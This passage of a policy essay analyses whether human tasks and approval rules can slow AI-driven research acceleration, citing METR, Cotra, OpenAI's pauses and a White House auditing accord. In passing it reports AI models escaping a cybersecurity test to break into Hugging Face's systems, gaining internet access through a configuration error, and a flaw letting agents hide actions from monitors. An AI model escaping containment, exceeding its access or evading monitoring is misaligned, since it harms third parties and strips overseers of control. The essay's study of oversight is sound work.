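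The finding about bottlenecks is hard to check because, as Mowshowitz notes, the analysis behind it was redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders know that METR saw no clear obstacle, but not whether it looked at staff time, review queues or new kinds of work.

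"No obvious bottleneck" is also compatible with a substantial slowing effect. If new human tasks had held progress to 1.9 times the old rate when it would otherwise have reached 2.5 times, METR would still have seen an acceleration. To detect the slowing, METR would need to know how fast research would have gone without those tasks.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than progress has. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the growth of effective compute. The exact figure depends on how much of the earlier progress came from software:

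$$\text{software speed-up}=\frac{1+s}{s}$$

Here s is software's share of earlier progress. If s was one half, software must now improve three times as fast as before, and if s was two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 after allowing for doubts about the size and cause of the acceleration.

Finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight in a model where σ is 1, so labour must become four times as productive to double the pace of software progress, and nine times as productive to triple it.

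Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This is an estimate of the labour needed to double the pace of progress, not a measurement of how fast anyone worked. It is equivalent to each researcher working about ten times as fast, which is more useful than having ten colleagues, because colleagues need coordinating.

Informal polls seem to support the figure. In October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions in the company's chat, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by about four. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

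The inference is sensitive to the weights and to σ. With a weight of 0.55 on labour instead of 0.5, labour must be 3.5 to 7.4 times as productive, rather than 4 to 9 times. If labour and experiments substitute less easily, with ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, the range is 5 to 22 times. More computing power for experiments would lower the required productivity. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase that computing power in step with its researchers' speed. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

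For example, with the 0.55 weight, making labour 4 times as productive speeds up software progress 2.1-fold. If the company also has twice the computing power for experiments that it would otherwise have had, labour needs to be only 2.3 times as productive for the same speedup. METR's finding that training compute didn't cause the acceleration doesn't rule out a contribution from extra computing power for experiments, because companies run experiments separately from their main training runs.

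### What a tenfold speed-up would mean for human tasks

If Cotra's estimate is right, it limits how much research work only people can do. By Tadepalli's formula for the ceiling, research labour can rise tenfold only if the human-only share is at most 10% when tasks are strict complements, 20% when σ is 0.3, and 41% when σ is 0.61. These limits assume unlimited AI labour, so with finite AI labour the share would have to be smaller.

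This doesn't fit well with a company where AI completes only 26% of the work by itself. If AI didn't also speed up the other 74%, the 2.2-fold limit calculated earlier (for σ = 0.61) would apply. So either AI greatly speeds up the tasks that people still lead, or Cotra's figure is too high. People who expect human tasks to slow research should favour the lower estimates of the speed-up and explain what else doubled the pace.

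Cotra's argument about diminishing returns also shows how human tasks could end the acceleration. Because ideas get harder to find, a constant tenfold speed-up can't keep progress at twice the old pace. Leading AI companies used to increase their staff about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth sustained the old pace, doubling it would require research labour to grow at least 5.8-fold a year. If staff kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the productivity gain from AI would also have to grow at least 2.4-fold a year.

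If people's remaining tasks, old and new, limited that gain to tenfold, progress would continue and the company would keep everything it had learned, but the pace would drift back towards the old rate. The first sign would be that the models' scores no longer rose at nearly twice their old speed. So far, the faster rise seems more likely to continue. Newer unreleased models led METR to consider a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

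### Why Lambert expects friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI models will become central to building their successors, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Lambert argues that as developers add more agents and computing power, they lose more of the benefit to friction and repeated work.

One reason is that agents are best at improving a single score. They can already run experiments that reduce a model's prediction error, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. According to Lambert, the best researchers stand out because they make many ideas work together. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, more than 90% of the challenge is gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else.

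Most of this concerns leftover tasks, because researchers were already combining ideas and balancing one score against another before they had agents. But such work could grow with the amount of AI research. If agents produce ten promising changes instead of two, a team has 45 pairs of changes that might interfere with each other, instead of one pair. Anthropic has seen a related problem outside engineering, where employees working with AI now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

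METR's assessment, published eight months after Lambert's essay, is evidence against a forecast of steady, unaccelerated progress. It is weaker evidence against Lambert's reasons, because the estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and Lambert already expected AI to improve quickly at those. Progress could double on such tasks while people still struggled to combine the results into a better model. Anthropic replies that most progress is incremental, and that Claude now excels at the cycle of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company expects acceleration to compound even if AI never acquires good research judgement, because each researcher can direct much more work.

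That reply holds only if directing ten times as much work takes less than ten times as much judgement. If each project still needs a fixed amount of attention from someone senior, the company will run out of that attention and the acceleration won't compound. The figures on meta-work are the best sign yet that attention is scarce, but they don't show whether the scarcity has delayed any training run.

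### Measures that would show new human work

Anthropic's other two proposed measurements are how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Along with the share of research that AI performs, they would help forecasters a good deal, but none of the three counts new human tasks. Four other measures would better show whether such tasks are appearing and slowing research.

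| Measure | Sign that new human tasks are slowing research | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours by task | A growing share of research time goes to tasks that did not exist a year earlier | People are doing new tasks that AI could already do |
| Review queues | Finished work waits longer for a person while chips sit idle | The company has too few reviewers, or the work doesn't affect AI research |
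| Hiring | The company pays more and hires faster for new kinds of research work | AI makes every employee more productive, so all are worth more |
| Age of tasks when automated | People keep new tasks as long as before, although AI is improving faster | Nobody has tried to automate them |

Staff hours are the most useful of these, provided the list of tasks can grow. A company could ask researchers to record their time every month, including any work that wasn't on the previous year's list. Suppose such work took up 2% of research hours in January and 12% in December. If AI could do none of it, that would be strong evidence of reinstatement. But if AI could do most of it within a few weeks, the new tasks would do little to slow AI research, even though people were busy with them.

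A review queue shows that people can't keep pace only if it is growing. Suppose 500 changes arrive for review each day and people can check 400. The queue grows by 100 a day, so after 20 days a new change waits five days, and the delay keeps growing. If an automated reviewer clears 150 of the 500, people can keep up and the queue shrinks. A long queue that stays the same length delays each change but doesn't limit how many get through.

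Measuring how old a task is when AI takes it over should involve at least two dates, one for when AI first does part of the task and one for when people stop doing it. For code review, Anthropic has published enough to estimate the first date, but people still review code. If companies recorded both dates for dozens of tasks, forecasters could see whether the gap was shrinking as models improved.

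Outsiders would also need to trust the figures. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that a third party survey or interview employees, managers and leaders, and that Anthropic specify more precisely which speed-up it means. The company now plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk-assessment teams have. METR's experience suggests that access alone isn't enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but the public learned this only in November. At Anthropic's current pace, that delay of nearly four months is long enough for a new human task to appear and for AI to start taking it over.

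## Human tasks kept by rule or by choice

People keep some research tasks because they do them better than AI, and others because a law, a company policy or public demand requires a person to do them. For example, a manager who picks experiments better than any model keeps that task for the first reason. If company policy also requires a manager to approve every large training run, the manager keeps that task even after a model can make the decision better.

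A task reserved for people by a rule can last much longer than one they keep only because they do it better than AI, since the rule still applies after AI catches up. Anthropic gives the example of elections, which greater intelligence cannot bring forward from the date set in a constitution. How long a task kept by rule lasts depends on whether people with authority want to keep the rule, can see whether companies follow it, and can make breaking it worse for companies than obeying it.

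Strictly speaking, keeping a task for people by rule is not reinstatement, because people needn't be better at it than machines. The economic models give no reason to expect such rules to appear or last, so a forecaster who relies on the rules is making a prediction about politics and company management.

### Two days of approval

Suppose a research cycle consists of 20 days of research and two days of waiting for a person to approve the next step. AI then speeds up the research but not the approval.

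| Speed of the research work | Days per cycle | Overall speed-up | Share of the cycle spent on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 22 | 1 | 9% |
| 2 times | 12 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 10 times | 4 | 5.5 | 50% |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 10 | 91% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 11 | 100% |

The company can never go more than 11 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, but a rule makes the limit stricter than usual. When people keep a task because they have an advantage in it, a company can partly make up for scarce human work with plentiful AI work. A rule that requires a person to approve every cycle prevents this substitution, so σ is zero for that step.

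Companies could get around the limit by making each cycle bigger. If one approval covers ten cycles' worth of research, the maximum speed-up rises from 11 to 110. They could also start the next cycle while they wait for approval. With enough reviewers, approval would delay each result by two days without limiting how many cycles fit into a year. To slow research reliably, the rule has to define how much work one approval covers and require the company to stop until it gets that approval.

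### OpenAI's pauses and reviews

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had since paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. The company still had its largest planned run on hold and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

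A month later OpenAI stopped again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company said it would resume only once it was "confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause it also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns.

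The two pauses add up to about 25 days, or 7% of a year, and other research continued during them. The total delay was longer because many projects had to wait for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems, but the company hasn't published a figure for it. On these figures alone, a forecaster would have little reason to move a date by more than a month or two.

A pause of fixed length loses more progress when research is moving faster. At ten times the historical pace, an eleven-day pause would lose as much progress as 110 days of research at the old pace. New human tasks that arrive at a fixed rate per year, however, matter less the faster AI takes over work.

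OpenAI also has standing safety reviews, which it set out on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed account. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

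These reviews only partly slow the feedback loop. Researchers can use a new model in isolated environments before the first review, so some of the benefit to AI research comes without approval. The review delays wider use, in which the model works with the company's source code and internal messages.

The reviews also depend on the company's leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders who are accountable for a delay can therefore end it unless the board objects.

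OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further and argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would be much closer to the two-day approval in the example, because the research itself would have to wait. OpenAI treats the most rigorous form of this documentation as an aspiration, and was still working on a framework.

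### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

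The White House said the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

This creates new work for people, quite possibly a good number of jobs, but it is unlikely to slow research. The auditor's job is to monitor, and none of the deadlines requires a training run to wait for the auditor's approval. The commitments are voluntary, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no date by which they must finish. An auditor could slow research indirectly by finding something alarming enough for the company or the government to act on.

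### Proposals for binding rules

Chan and colleagues propose stronger measures. They want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how far they have automated their research and what is holding it back. Current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. Outside evaluators could also test models before staff use them, or work inside the companies as supervisors, following the example of the US agencies that supervise nuclear plants and national banks.

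They also suggest conditions for continuing development, such as adequate safety measures or wider consultation. Governments could prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres, and could limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period.

A limit of that kind could slow progress even if AI did all the research. For example, if the law allowed no more than one year's worth of progress, at the historical pace, in any six months, progress could be at most twice as fast as before. But a regulator would have to measure capabilities well enough to enforce the limit. METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent acceleration varied widely with the assumptions, so a company and its regulator could easily disagree about whether the company had broken the law.

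Chan and colleagues stress that governments must prepare these measures in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. For example, a law that takes two years to pass would come too late to slow an acceleration that lasts one year.

### If competitors don't stop

Every company that waits for approval loses time to companies that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

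In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not commit to doing so.

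Anthropic argues that a pause by one company is possible immediately but "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, because it mostly changes which company is in front. How far this is right depends on how long the pause is compared with the company's lead. Suppose one company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and both advance at the same pace. A one-month pause by the leader would delay the world's most advanced AI by one month, but a six-month pause would delay it by only two, because the rival would take the lead.

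A short pause by a company with a clear lead can delay the frontier by the full length of the pause, but a long pause can't. OpenAI paused in September for a different purpose, to repair its defences, which didn't require anyone else to stop.

Anthropic's argument also suits Anthropic, because it lets the company keep going for as long as its rivals do. If every company accepts it, none will pause first. After OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be difficult. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance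 of frontier AI, part II* promised that concrete proposals for pacing would come "soon".

Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A national law could bind all the companies in one country, but each country would still need to verify that the others were slowing down too. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever secretly continues could take the lead. Countries have built systems to verify arms agreements, but this took decades. A credible pause also needs agreement on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

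### Approval without understanding

Reviewers can follow a rule fully and still not know what they are approving. Suppose a reviewer has 16 working hours to check the 40 experiments in a research cycle, or 24 minutes for each. If AI runs 400 experiments in the same cycle, the reviewer has only 2.4 minutes for each.

Scale already makes human oversight difficult. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow, and that the company acknowledges many actions during training happen without a person looking at each one. Chan and colleagues add that people who take less part in research may lose both the expertise and the opportunity to spot problems. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks, saying "I don't understand why", and when it is no longer clear what the past days' work amounted to.

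A two-day approval by a reviewer who doesn't understand the work slows research as much as a careful two-day review would. I doubt a rule requiring such approvals would last, though. If reviewers approve everything, the company can reasonably question the wait, and the rule's defenders will have no refusals to cite.

Reuters reported that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. Reviewers who can't check repairs have to take the company's word that the problems are fixed.

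### Handing the review to AI

Companies can also keep the rule and give most of the work to AI. Suppose AI handles 19 of every 20 approvals instantly, and a person spends two days on the twentieth. The average wait falls from two days to a tenth of a day, and the maximum speed-up rises from 11 to 220. The company could still truthfully say that its process includes human review.

AI already does some checking that people used to do, as with Anthropic's automated code reviewer. At OpenAI, automated investigators first examine suspicious behaviour by agents, and people then decide whether to pause the work. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. This automation makes sense because people couldn't read everything the agents do, but it means that the need for human time limits research only when the automated system raises an alarm.

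Even then, people may not act as quickly as the policy requires. In August, OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if it triggered the most serious kind of alert and they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In the September incident, staff began to investigate three minutes after the system detected the behaviour, but stopped the work only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. If this was the most serious kind of alert, they took about five times as long as the policy allowed.

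Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. That is a strong reason to keep people in charge of reviews, but it may not stop a company under pressure from handing them to AI.

Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI builds its own successors and people spend most of their effort overseeing and verifying the work. The pace of research would then depend on computing power or the discovery of more efficient methods, not on how fast people work.

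### Whether slowing down is worth the cost

Approval rules have a major advantage over tasks that people keep by being better at them, because governments and companies can decide how much the rules slow AI research and can tighten them when AI improves. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay that puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic thinks that slowing down to gain time would probably be good if it could be done effectively.

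The main drawbacks are delayed benefits, such as new medical treatments, and the risk that less cautious developers catch up. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours. Rules that applied equally to all companies above a published capability threshold would reduce that danger, though somebody would still have to choose the threshold.

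The pressure to drop a rule also grows with how much it slows research. When the research in each cycle takes 20 days, removing a two-day approval makes the company 10% faster. Once AI has cut the research to two days, removing the approval doubles the company's speed, and when the research takes a fifth of a day, removing it makes the company 11 times as fast. If the research took no time, the company would stop for approval about 180 times a year, each time with the next step ready to start.
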